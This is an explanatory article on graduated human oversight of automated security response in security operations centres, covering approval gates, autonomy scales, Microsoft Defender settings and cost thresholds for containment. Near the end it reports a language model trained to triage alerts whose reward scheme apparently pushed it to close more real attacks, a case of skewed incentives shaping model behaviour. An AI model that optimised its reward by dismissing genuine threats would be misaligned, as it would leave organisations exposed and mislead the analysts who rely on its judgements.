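# Graduated human oversight of automated security systems

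## Automated security response and the people who oversee it

Automated security response is the use of software to act against a suspected attack on computers or networks. Within seconds, the software can cut a laptop off from the network, lock a user's account or block traffic from a suspicious address. People also do this work by hand. They and their tools make up a security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Under graduated human oversight, some automated actions need a person's approval and others do not, and which actions need it can change with the circumstances.

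Analysts are the people in a SOC who investigate alerts and approve or take action. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that something may be an attack, though usually it is not. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. This is mainly because harmless events are so much more common than attacks. If one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, even a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags just 1% of harmless events will raise about a hundred false positives (harmless events mistaken for attacks) for each correct alert.

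### One alert, from detection to containment

Suppose an employee in a company's accounts department opens a spreadsheet attached to an email, and the spreadsheet installs a program that lets an outsider control the laptop. On Saturday night the outsider runs Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords from a computer's memory. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each computer and records what its programs do, matches the activity to a known attack tool and raises an alert.

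The alert then goes to a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines SIEM as software that collects logs from across a network and compares them with rules and with a baseline of normal activity. An analyst using it can see that the employee's login has just been used to open two file servers for the first time. The analyst also looks for innocent explanations. For example, the company may have hired security testers, who also use Mimikatz.

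If the analyst concludes that the attack is real, the next step is containment, which means limiting the attack's spread. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can do this by running a playbook, a predefined sequence of steps. The playbook for this alert might isolate the laptop, disable the employee's account and open a ticket for whoever will clean the machine.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, follows much the same order. Staff analyse suspicious events, declare an incident when the events meet set criteria, judge how severe it is and contain it before the attacker's software is removed and the systems are restored. The guidance advises organisations to consider letting their tools perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving an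 infected computer to an isolated network. It more firmly recommends that they let staff choose containment actions manually, either instead of the automated ones or alongside them. The organisation's leadership, rather than the SOC, may hold the authority for the most drastic actions, such as shutting down a critical service.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A SOC can fail to act on a real attack, or it can act on a false positive.

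The 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the HSE, is a well-documented case of the first error. The main source is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned. On 31 March 2021 antivirus software on one workstation detected Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike, another tool that ransomware groups commonly use. The software was in monitor mode, so it blocked neither. The attacker was quiet in April but became active again on 7 May. That day, according to a summary by HHS, the US health department, the antivirus software identified Cobalt Strike on six servers. On 13 May an outside security provider emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threat events on at least 16 systems, dating back to 7 May. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers. At about 1 a.m. the next day the attacker launched ransomware, which encrypts files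 so that their owner cannot use them.

Patients and hospital staff suffered the consequences. Doctors and nurses lost access to patient records and laboratory systems and went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months. Containment began only at 05:10, four hours after the launch, when staff on a call decided to cut every connection of the national health network. The HSE then switched off all its IT systems. Isolating one workstation in March would have inconvenienced one employee, but nobody can say whether it would have stopped the attack, since the attacker might have found another way in. Two organisations that acted on their alerts escaped. One hospital reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. Ireland's Department of Health had EDR software installed on most of its systems, which blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them.

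An example of the second error occurred in April 2025, when Microsoft's Entra ID service, which many organisations use to check their employees' logins, wrongly flagged accounts as having leaked passwords and locked them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation is A Good Way* (2025), a first-hand account from one affected organisation, reports that a new Microsoft application had appeared in its systems at five on Saturday morning and that Microsoft's service health page showed nothing wrong. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that even people who log in without a password were locked out. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported that Microsoft had generated the false alerts inadvertently. Employees could not log in, and administrators had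 to work out why. Many organisations were affected at the same time because they all relied on the same automated check.

The harm from a false positive depends on what the software switches off. Wrongly locking an account may disrupt someone's morning, while wrongly shutting down a hospital's laboratory system would look more like the HSE's first day without computers. The harm from a missed attack depends on what the attacker can reach next. In both cases, most of the harm falls on people outside the SOC. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns of a slower effect, that an expensive SOAR platform may go unused where staff distrust automated responses.

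### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's role in an automated response, such as isolating the laptop in the accounts department. With a human in the loop, the SOAR software prepares the isolation, shows an analyst the evidence and may not act until the analyst approves. This pause is called an approval gate. With a human on the loop, the software isolates the laptop by itself while an analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, the software isolates the laptop by itself, and analysts can learn of it only afterwards, from a log.

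*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in a decision. The process cannot produce a decision without the contribution of a person in the loop. When a person is on the loop, the process produces a decision by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it.

A practical test is to ask what happens to the laptop if the analyst does nothing. If it stays connected, the analyst was in the loop. If it goes offline, the analyst was on the loop if they had a real chance to intervene, and out of it otherwise. By this test, an analyst who approves every request without reading it is still in the loop, even if it does little good. An approval request that expires after ten minutes, after which the software isolates the laptop anyway, is closer to a chance to veto than to a requirement for approval.

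Writers use these labels differently, so it is safer to rely on the test. Baum and Laux count a person who reviews logs afterwards and adjusts the settings as on the loop, in a delayed form, because that person corrects future decisions. The review comes too late for the laptop itself, so "out of the loop" describes that case better. One analyst can also be out of the loop for log searches, on the loop for laptops and in the loop for the company's main login server, all on the same night.

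### Why approving everything and automating everything both fail

If a human must approve every action, the Saturday-night alert waits for an analyst who is asleep. The laptop stays connected while the attacker tries the stolen passwords on other machines, sometimes within minutes. Having someone awake does not guarantee the right decision either, since people can review only so many alerts and they misjudge some of those. On 13 May 2021, HSE staff looked into a warning from the hospital that later escaped and wrongly concluded that the suspicious activity came from the hospital rather than from the HSE's own servers.

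Letting software make the decisions has also led to failures. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares the two approaches by simulating the same 73 attacks over two days under each. In one version, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, a language model judged each alert first. If it answered "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, the system immediately isolated the machine or account. If it answered "benign", the system closed the alert. A person saw only the remaining alerts.

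| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic version was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model dismissed real ones as harmless. It also took 16 containment actions a day, two of them against innocent activity, such as an engineer's work during an emergency. Requiring a confidence of 0.95 helped only a little, leaving 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrong.

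These figures come from a simulator, and some of its assumptions favor the automated version while others favor the human one. Real attacks are much rarer than 73 in two days. With fewer attacks among the same amount of harmless activity, wrongful isolations would make up a larger share of the automatic actions. Canale drew the reviewers' delays from a working-hours distribution, which probably makes the human version look faster than it would be in a SOC with nobody on duty at night.

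### The three variables of graduated oversight

Graduated oversight sets a level of autonomy (how much the system may decide and do without a person) for each kind of action, rather than one level for the whole system. That level can depend on the action, the system's confidence that the attack is real, and whether a person is available to ask.

How much oversight an action needs depends partly on how disruptive it is and how easily it can be undone. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for AI agents in a security operations center, lets agents look up logs without permission. Reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically once a separate AI component has checked the reasoning behind it. Actions in the highest tier run only after an analyst presses an approval button.

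A disruptive action needs better evidence than a mild one, so the system's confidence matters too. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026), which combines fixed rules with a language model, keeps a person in the loop when the response may interrupt a legitimate service or the evidence is too weak to justify acting alone. An organisation can make this a rule, for instance by always requiring approval before containment for medium-risk events. Whether the system's confidence is reliable is a separate problem, as the small effect of the stricter threshold in Canale's simulation suggests.

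Availability is the chance that a qualified person will answer in time to matter. It depends on how fast the attack moves as much as on the staff rota. An analyst who will be back on Monday is available for an intrusion that unfolds over weeks, but not for one that will reach the file servers before midnight. Availability also requires authority, so a junior analyst who is awake but not allowed to take the payroll system offline is not available for that decision.

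On a Tuesday afternoon, with hired testers in the building and an analyst at the next desk, it makes sense for the software to ask the analyst before isolating the laptop. On Saturday night, with the same evidence and no one to answer, it might isolate the laptop and leave a note, since the employee is probably not using it and an analyst can reconnect it later. If the machine is instead the payroll server on the night before payday, the case for isolating it is much weaker, even with the same evidence and no one in the office. A milder step looks better, such as blocking the server's outgoing connections while the system telephones an engineer. The designer has to decide beforehand how long the system waits for a person (the timeout) and what it does if no one answers in that time (the default action).

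### Automation and autonomy

A level of autonomy describes what a system is permitted to do on its own, but "autonomy" can also mean an ability, and an organisation that confuses the two can lose its oversight. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) draws on robotics to distinguish automation from autonomy as an ability. Automation carries out predefined tasks, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. Autonomy means adapting to situations that the designers did not explicitly program the system to handle.

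A playbook is automation. It isolates the laptop the same way every time. If the attacker has already used the stolen password to move to a file server, the playbook does nothing about that unless somebody wrote a step for it. An autonomous system could trace the password to the file server and contain the attack there, but it could also do something nobody had foreseen.

Mayoral-Vilches worries about buyers who mistake automated security products for autonomous ones. They believe that a product can handle surprises, so they withdraw the people who used to handle them, and attackers look for the situations that its designers didn't plan for. His main example is XBOW, an AI system that searches for security flaws by attacking software with permission. It topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform for reporting such flaws. XBOW's maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's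 security team reviewed the findings before submitting them.

The argument is limited because XBOW attacks systems rather than defending them, and because Mayoral-Vilches, who develops his own security agent, does not measure how often a misleading label has led a SOC to cut its oversight. His grades for particular products date from mid-2025 and have held up less well than the distinction.

In a security operations centre, how much a system may do without asking is separate from how adaptable it is. A simple playbook may have permission to isolate any computer in the company without asking, while a highly adaptive AI agent may have permission only to read logs. The playbook's owners can read its steps in advance and work out what it will do to a computer. They can't predict the agent's actions this way, which is a reason to limit what it may do alone, even if its judgement is usually better.

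## Levels of autonomy, from approving every action to full automation

Scales of machine autonomy long predate automated SOCs. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards.

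A level 5 system acts only if a person approves, while a level 6 system acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. If a laptop in the accounts department is attacked on a Saturday night and nobody responds, a level 5 system leaves it connected and a level 6 system isolates it.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The ten levels mostly describe how a person and a computer choose an action and carry it out, but a system also has to collect information and analyse it first. They treated these as four separate stages, each with its own level. A single level could not describe a SOC where software collects every log and ranks every alert, an analyst chooses the containment, and software isolates the laptop when the analyst presses a button.

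### Borrowing from self-driving cars

Security authors have mostly borrowed a simpler scale, the six levels of driving automation in standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering association. The levels run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) praises the standard because regulators, manufacturers and insurers all understand it, and because the safeguards can grow with the level. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, sketches six similar levels for AI agents of every kind as a starting point for discussion. The most developed scale for security operations centres is the five-level one in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025).

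| Level | Driving (SAE J3016) | SOC (Mohsin and colleagues) | AI agents (Reavis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver does everything | Analysts do everything | AI informs, people act |
| 1 | Car helps with steering or speed | Software ranks alerts and recommends actions | AI acts after a person approves each action |
| 2 | Car steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | Software prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions | AI carries out a plan that a person approved |
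| 3 | Car drives in set conditions, driver takes over when asked | Software handles defined tasks, analysts supervise and take the exceptions | AI acts within set boundaries and asks beyond them |
| 4 | Car drives itself in set conditions | Software runs most of the SOC, people audit it | AI acts broadly, people watch for anomalies |
| 5 | Car drives itself anywhere | (no such level) | AI sets its own goals |

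The same level number means different things in different columns. A Level 2 car steers without the driver's approval, so the driver is on the loop. Mohsin and colleagues' Level 2 software needs an analyst's approval before it isolates a critical server, so the analyst is in the loop for that action. A buyer can't tell from the label "Level 2" alone whether a product will isolate a computer without approval.

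The borrowing also lost two things that matter for a SOC at night. One is Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, the time-limited veto, which is not a separate level on any of the three newer scales. The other is a person who is already there to take over. A Level 3 car can hand over to its driver because the driver is sitting in it, but the analyst who receives a Level 3 SOC's exceptions may be at home asleep.

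### Five levels for a security operations centre

Mohsin and colleagues give an example of each level. At Level 0, analysts read raw logs and block addresses one by one. At Level 1, a SIEM scores alerts by severity, and analysts decide whether to act on its recommendations, such as resetting a password or quarantining a file. At Level 2, a SOAR platform starts its isolation playbook as soon as it detects malware but waits for confirmation before acting on a critical server or a privileged account. At Level 3, AI agents delete phishing emails, block addresses and isolate infected computers by themselves, and analysts step in when the software reports low confidence or an unfamiliar situation. At Level 4, the software also contains ransomware, starts the recovery, writes the incident report and updates its own detection models, which leaves analysts with audit and policy work.

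The Level 2 example already contains more than one level of autonomy, because the same playbook treats an ordinary laptop and a critical server differently. That distinction is sensible, but rating the whole platform with a single number would hide it.

To place a task on the scale, the framework has a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how explainable the system is, how well it has performed so far and how certain it is. Human involvement is H = 1 − A.

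Suppose both weights are 0.5, and isolating the payroll server has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8. (These numbers are invented, since Mohsin and colleagues do not fix the weights or explain how to measure the inputs.) With trust at 0.3, autonomy is 0.58, which is Level 2, so a person has to approve the isolation. With trust at 0.9, autonomy is 0.94, which is Level 4, so nobody has to approve it, even though a wrong isolation would do just as much damage. With trust at 1, the formula allows full autonomy for any action, however dangerous. Mohsin and colleagues clearly don't want that, because elsewhere they require human control over taking down a service. The formula is best read as a general principle that trust should raise autonomy, and risk and complexity should lower it. It also has no term for availability, so it gives the same result on Tuesday afternoon and on Saturday night.

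The framework expresses its trust thresholds for particular tasks only as "low", "medium" or "high". Blocking an address already known to be malicious has an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0 and needs high trust. Sorting phishing emails, with a person reviewing the results, has 0.4 to 0.7 and needs medium trust. Investigating a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) has 0.1 to 0.3 and is marked low. The ordering is reasonable, but to use it a SOC would have to define high trust for itself, for instance as a maximum share of wrongful blocks among the last thousand.

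Mohsin and colleagues also describe how three kinds of work change across the levels. In alert handling, the software groups related alerts at Level 1 and closes those it classifies as false at Levels 2 and 3. In investigation, it reconstructs the attacker's path at Level 2 and proposes a root cause at Level 3, which analysts then check. In response, it recommends containment at Level 1, runs a playbook after confirmation at Level 2 and runs low-risk playbooks on its own at Level 3. Closing an alert can be as consequential as isolating a machine. In Canale's simulation, the automatic version missed attacks partly because the model had classified them as harmless. Mohsin and colleagues keep analysts reviewing the closed alerts, which uses up some of the time the automation was supposed to save.

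### A test in a simulated port

The framework's one trial took place in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The range used 55 virtual machines to imitate a seaport. Teams of four attackers and ten defenders fought over the port's depth sensors, an iron-ore conveyor belt and an autonomous train. The defenders worked with CyberAlly, an assistant that the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT models and trained on earlier exercises.

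CyberAlly started at Level 1, where analysts checked everything it produced. It spent most of the trial at Level 2 and rose to Level 3 for tasks the researchers considered low-risk. Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, typical investigation time from three hours to one, and mean time to respond from eight hours to 90 minutes.

Those improvements are large, but they provide little evidence about the levels. Mohsin and colleagues describe no second team that faced the same attacks without the assistant, so some of the gain may have come from practice. No one ran the same task at two different levels, which would help a designer choose between Level 2 and Level 3, and no one tested Level 4 as a way of running a whole SOC. When CyberAlly detected abnormal commands to the train's control system, it isolated some of the industrial controllers before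 suggesting a wider inspection. Whether that was "low-risk" is debatable. Analysts reversed some unintended blocks during the exercises, but there is no count of them, and a count of mistaken actions is the figure most relevant to giving the software more freedom.

### Where prior approval ends

*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, a paper by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, adapts the same driving levels into four roles. An Assistant (Levels 1–2) gives recommendations and never acts independently. An Auto-Pilot (Levels 2–3) carries out predefined actions in stable conditions. A Companion (Levels 3–4) reasons through difficult cases with an analyst. An Operator (Level 4 and above) makes decisions and acts on them within limits, for example to contain an attack in real time.

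The roles are easier to picture than numbered levels, but their order mixes permission with ability. A Companion ranks above an Auto-Pilot because it handles harder problems, even though it might only discuss them with the analyst, while the Auto-Pilot isolates laptops without approval.

Yaich and colleagues sorted 29 SOC functions by how much deliberation and attention they need and how many people they involve. They classed carrying out a containment action as an individual task that needs little thought, and selecting the response as slow, attentive work for several people. Very few functions combined quick thinking, low attention and a single person, the conditions that most favour automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had made a similar argument, that software can carry out a decision while people still make it. Yaich and colleagues also expect the right level of automation to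 vary between functions and even between phases of one task. They have not yet tested any of this in a working SOC.

On all of these scales, the system gains the most authority at the point where a person stops approving each action beforehand. If nobody responds to a request to isolate a laptop, the system leaves it connected below that point and isolates it above. The likely mistake also changes from a missed attack to a wrongful shutdown. Sheridan and Verplank put this point between levels 5 and 6, Mohsin and colleagues between 2 and 3, and Reavis between 1 and 2, where an agent no longer needs approval for each action in a plan. An organisation that adopts any of the scales should find this point first, because the other distinctions matter less.

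### Microsoft Defender's five settings

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product, is an example of levels of autonomy in everyday use. Until September 2026, an alert in Defender usually started an automated investigation of the affected computer. The software examined files, running programs and system settings, and classified each item as malicious, suspicious or no threat. It could then quarantine a file, stop a service or remove a scheduled task. If it found the same item on other computers, it investigated those too, but a person had to approve expanding the investigation to ten or more of them.

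Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five settings that let administrators decide how much automated remediation needs permission. An organisation can choose a setting separately for each group of computers. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* describes what happens after each verdict.

| Setting | Item judged malicious | Item judged suspicious |
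|---|---|---|
| No automated response | No investigation and no action | No investigation and no action |
| Semi, approval for all folders | Action waits | Action waits |
| Semi, approval for core folders | Action waits if the file is in an operating system folder, otherwise runs | Action waits |
| Semi, approval for non-temporary folders | Action runs if the file is in a temporary folder, otherwise waits | Action waits |
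| Full | Action runs | No automatic action listed |

Two of the three semi-automatic settings use a file's location as a rough guide to the damage that removing it could do. Quarantining a genuine Windows system file might stop the computer from working, while quarantining something in the downloads folder rarely matters much. The rule is easy to understand and takes little effort to apply. However, an attacker who has gained administrator rights can exploit it by putting a malicious program in the Windows folder, where it won't be removed until a person approves.

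Suppose Defender judges that the program the spreadsheet installed on the accounts department's laptop is malicious. If the program is in the downloads folder, three of the five settings remove it on Saturday night: full automation and the two semi-automatic settings that consider location. If the setting requires approval for all folders, the removal waits in a queue. If nobody approves it within seven days, the request expires and Defender treats it as refused.

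In July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would end the separate investigation feature in early September. According to Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), detection and response now run automatically as part of Defender's always-on antivirus protection. The notice does not state what will happen to the queue for file approvals. Everywan, a company that sells managed security services, reported in *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) that all five settings were still in the documentation on 31 August, the day before the change was due.

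### The change of default and the 40% figure

Most organisations probably never change a setting like this, so the default matters a great deal. Defender's automated investigations originally required approval for every action, but customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020 got full automation by default. *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on Microsoft's product blog, announced that from 16 February 2021 the same default would apply to existing customers who had signed up for preview features. The post gave better detection and a new ability to undo actions as reasons. Levels that administrators had already set for particular groups of computers did not change. Other existing customers who had never defined any groups kept the old default of approving every action, and Everywan suspects that some of them have let Defender's proposed actions expire for years.

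According to the post, Defender had also removed 40% more samples of high-confidence malware over the past year for organisations that used full automation than for those on lower levels. Microsoft has used this figure to recommend full automation ever since. Everywan found it still in the documentation in August 2026, still described as covering "the past year".

This is weak evidence that the setting caused the difference, because customers chose their own settings. For much of that year the default was semi-automatic, so an organisation on full automation had usually either changed the setting or joined recently. Such customers may have had more computers, or met more malware, than those who kept the default. Microsoft does not say whether the 40% is per customer or per computer. The "lower levels" may also include customers who had turned automated response off, for whom the feature removed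 nothing.

The figure also leaves out how many harmless files full automation removed, and it covers only high-confidence malware, the easiest case for automation. To measure the setting's effect, Microsoft would have to assign it at random to similar groups of computers and count both the malware missed and the harmless files removed.

Even so, the true effect is probably not zero. Under full automation a proposed removal goes ahead, while under the strictest semi-automatic setting it fails if nobody checks the queue for a week. According to the post, long waits for approval leave companies at high risk. Some of the 40% may therefore reflect how often customers neglected the queue. If so, it is a good argument against requiring approval when nobody is checking the queue, but a weaker one when an analyst is on duty.

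### Isolation without approval

In November 2022 Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption, a feature that takes more drastic action than quarantining a file. It combines evidence from email, logins and computers into a single incident. When it detects an attack in progress, it cuts the affected computer off from others or disables the user's account.

Defender doesn't ask before doing anything like that, even when an administrator has chosen "require approval for all folders". According to Microsoft's current instructions, the semi-automatic level lets attack disruption act "without the need for manual approval". On the accounts department's laptop, Defender could wait a week for approval to remove a file, yet disconnect the whole machine within moments.

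One argument for this arrangement is that a verdict on a single file may rest on weak evidence, whereas attack disruption is meant to act only when several sources indicate the same attack. An attacker moving through a network by hand also does more damage per minute than a file in a folder, and an analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop later. But "semi" refers to the approval of file removals, and an administrator could easily assume it covers everything Defender does.

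Opting a group of computers out of automatic containment is also awkward. The administrator has to set the group to "no automated response", which Microsoft advises against for all but a few machines and warns will affect automated investigation. A hospital that wants a doctor or an engineer to agree before anyone disconnects its laboratory computers may therefore have to give up automatic malware removal on them, even though it was only worried about disconnection.

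Microsoft's security products may disconnect a computer without approval, but Defender for Office 365 requires approval to delete suspicious messages or switch off external mail forwarding. It requires this even though the deletion is "soft", meaning administrators can reverse it. The security blog jeffreyappel.nl describes an option, off by default, to delete certain groups of similar messages automatically. Groups of more than 10,000 messages still need a person's approval.

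### A level for each action

These differences are defensible, since disconnecting a computer and deleting an email differ in consequences and urgency. But they mean that no single level of autonomy usefully describes a whole security system. For the Defender customer on the semi-automatic setting, humans are in the loop for a suspicious file, on the loop for containment if an analyst is watching, and out of the loop for containment if no one is watching, such as overnight.

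Reavis asks whether one AI system should have Level 3 autonomy for some actions and Level 1 for others, and worries that this would make a scale unwieldy. A single number is easier to explain to a board or an insurer, but the extra work of setting separate levels looks manageable for a SOC. The list of actions that can do serious harm is short: isolating a computer, disabling an account, blocking traffic, deleting data, shutting down a service and a few others. The SOC can choose a level for each based on how much harm a mistake would do, and can vary that level with who is on duty.

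A playbook can contain several levels of autonomy. The playbook for the accounts department's laptop could open a ticket and isolate the machine immediately, but wait for approval before disabling the account if its owner is the only person who can run the payroll. With one level for the whole playbook, the SOC would have to choose between leaving the laptop connected until someone responds and locking the payroll account without approval.

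Tooling often limits this approach. Reavis argues that a level means little unless technical controls enforce it: a policy that confines an AI agent to test systems is useless if the agent has the password to the live ones. Similarly, if a product has one switch for both file removal and containment, a SOC can set separate approval levels for the two on paper but can't enforce them. Before buying a product, it's worth asking the vendor for a list of every action the software can take and the setting that makes each one wait for approval.

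## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

To choose a level of autonomy for each action, a security operations center (SOC) has to compare the harm of acting on a false positive with the harm of leaving an attack alone. Decision theory provides a simple threshold for deciding whether acting is better than doing nothing, and the SOC can extend it slightly to work out how much a person's answer to an approval request would improve that decision.

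### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Let L be the loss that acting now prevents if the attack is real, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting gains L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The threshold is 50% if a wrongful action would do as much harm as the attack, and 1% if the attack would do 99 times as much harm.

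The probability p can be much lower than the detector's accuracy. Suppose one event in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, 100 belong to attacks and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 and that isolating it during a real attack prevents a loss of $20,000. (All figures in this example are invented.) The threshold is 200/(200 + 20,000), or about 1%, so an alert with a 9% chance of being a real attack justifies isolation. For a payment server, wrongful isolation might cost $100,000 and isolation during an attack might prevent a loss of $500,000. The threshold is then about 17%, so the same alert doesn't justify isolation.

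The laptop result is uncomfortable because ten of every eleven isolated laptops would not be compromised. Isolation is still worthwhile under the rule because those ten mistakes cost $2,000 in total, while the one correct isolation saves $20,000. But this assumes that each mistake costs the same, however many came before it. Employees who keep losing access to their laptops will complain until somebody turns the system off, so a realistic C has to include some of the cost of those complaints and the shutdown.

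More evidence can change the decision about the server. If a second, independent detector of the same quality also flags it, p rises from 9% to about 91%. Independence is a strong assumption, because hired testers running Mimikatz could set off both detectors.

### What a person's answer is worth

The software can also ask an analyst. Suppose the analyst answers instantly and is always right. The software would have isolated the laptop without asking, so the analyst helps only by preventing wrongful isolations, which saves 91% of $200, or about $180 per alert. The software would have left the payment server connected, so the analyst helps by catching real attacks, which saves 9% of $500,000, or about $45,000 per alert. In general, the answer is worth at most the smaller of pL and (1 − p)C.

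| Action | C | L | Threshold | Best choice at p = 9% without asking | Most an answer can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1.0% | Act | $180 |
| Isolate the payment server | $100,000 | $500,000 | 16.7% | Don't act | $45,000 |
| Block the payment server's outgoing connections | $5,000 | $300,000 | 1.6% | Act | $4,500 |
| Isolate the main login server | $100,000 | $20 million | 0.5% | Act | $91,000 |

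These figures are upper limits because real analysts make mistakes and the attacker keeps working while the software waits for them. For the laptop, a two-minute check may be worthwhile when analysts aren't busy, but not if the attacker gets much further in the meantime. An approval gate makes much more sense for the payment server. The software can block the server's outgoing connections while it waits for approval, since a 9% alert is well above the threshold for doing so.

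### Reversibility, scope and importance

An action that someone can undo quickly has a lower C. Suppose the $100,000 for the payment server represents ten hours of failed payments. If an engineer can reconnect the server within an hour, C falls to $10,000 and the threshold to about 2%, so the 9% alert now justifies isolation. The same mistake can cost more on a Saturday night, when nobody notices it until morning, than at noon on a Tuesday. Reconnecting the server also doesn't bring back customers who paid a competitor instead, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the organisation has practised undoing its own actions.

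The number of systems matters partly because mistakes come in groups. One faulty detection rule can flag every computer in a company within minutes, much as Microsoft's faulty leaked-password alerts locked accounts at many organisations at once. Wrongly isolating a hundred computers in one morning could stop the business, while the same number spread over a year would be a nuisance. So it is reasonable to let software isolate a few computers without approval and require approval beyond some number.

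Importance is less straightforward, because it raises both C and L. In the table, isolating the login server has a lower threshold than isolating the laptop, since an attacker who controls that server can log in as anyone. If critical servers always required approval, the login server would stay connected on a night when nobody answers. Yet an analyst's answer is worth more for this server than for any other case in the table. The software should therefore ask if someone can answer quickly, and isolate the server if nobody does. This depends heavily on C. If shutting every employee out costs $5 million rather than $100,000, the threshold rises to 20% and the software should leave the server connected.

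### Estimating the losses

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, calculated a threshold from the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. They assumed that containment costs the same whether or not the attack is real, and so divided that cost by the whole expected loss. (This is the same rule as before, if L is what remains of the prevented loss after paying for containment.) With containment at $15 million, an expected loss of $92.58 million and a 73.9% chance that the attacker succeeds, the threshold is

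15 / (0.739 × 92.58) = 21.9%

If the chance of an attack being under way on any given day is 2%, a single alert from a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a 3% false-positive rate raises that chance to about 38%. That is high enough for the software to isolate the network.

The arithmetic is clear but relies on weak inputs. The $15 million is roughly the ransom that Caesars paid, which has little to do with the cost of disconnecting a network. The $92.58 million is an annual figure that already allows for the attacker's chance of success, so the formula counts that chance twice. Hossain and Calboreanu show that a containment cost of $5 million would lower the threshold to 7.3%, and $35 million would raise it to 51.1%. If the initial chance of an attack were one in 1,000 instead of 2%, the same alert would mean only about a 3% chance of an attack, and the software would do nothing.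 An organisation that can't narrow down these inputs shouldn't rely much on a threshold given to three significant figures.

Ratings are easier to obtain than dollar amounts. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 5 for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each computer. The defender's penalty is the confidentiality rating when an attacker reads data and the integrity rating when an attacker alters it. The penalty for shutting down the application is the availability rating, and the penalty for restricting its connections is half that. If a server is rated 4 for all three, the penalty per time step is 8 points when an attacker reads and alters its data, 4 for a shutdown and 2 for a restriction. If either response would stop the attack completely, the thresholds are 50% for the shutdown and 25% for the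 restriction. The scale is too narrow to represent a payment server whose wrongful isolation costs 500 times as much as a laptop's.

Developers sometimes set the losses unintentionally. Canale trained a small language model to sort alerts, giving it 1 point for closing a false positive, half a point for sending an attack to an analyst, nothing for sending a false positive to an analyst, and minus 1 point for closing an attack. Under these rewards, the model scores higher on average by closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack, a threshold far too high for most SOCs. Before training with these rewards, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six separate runs. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but could not confirm it.

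### When the confidence figure is wrong

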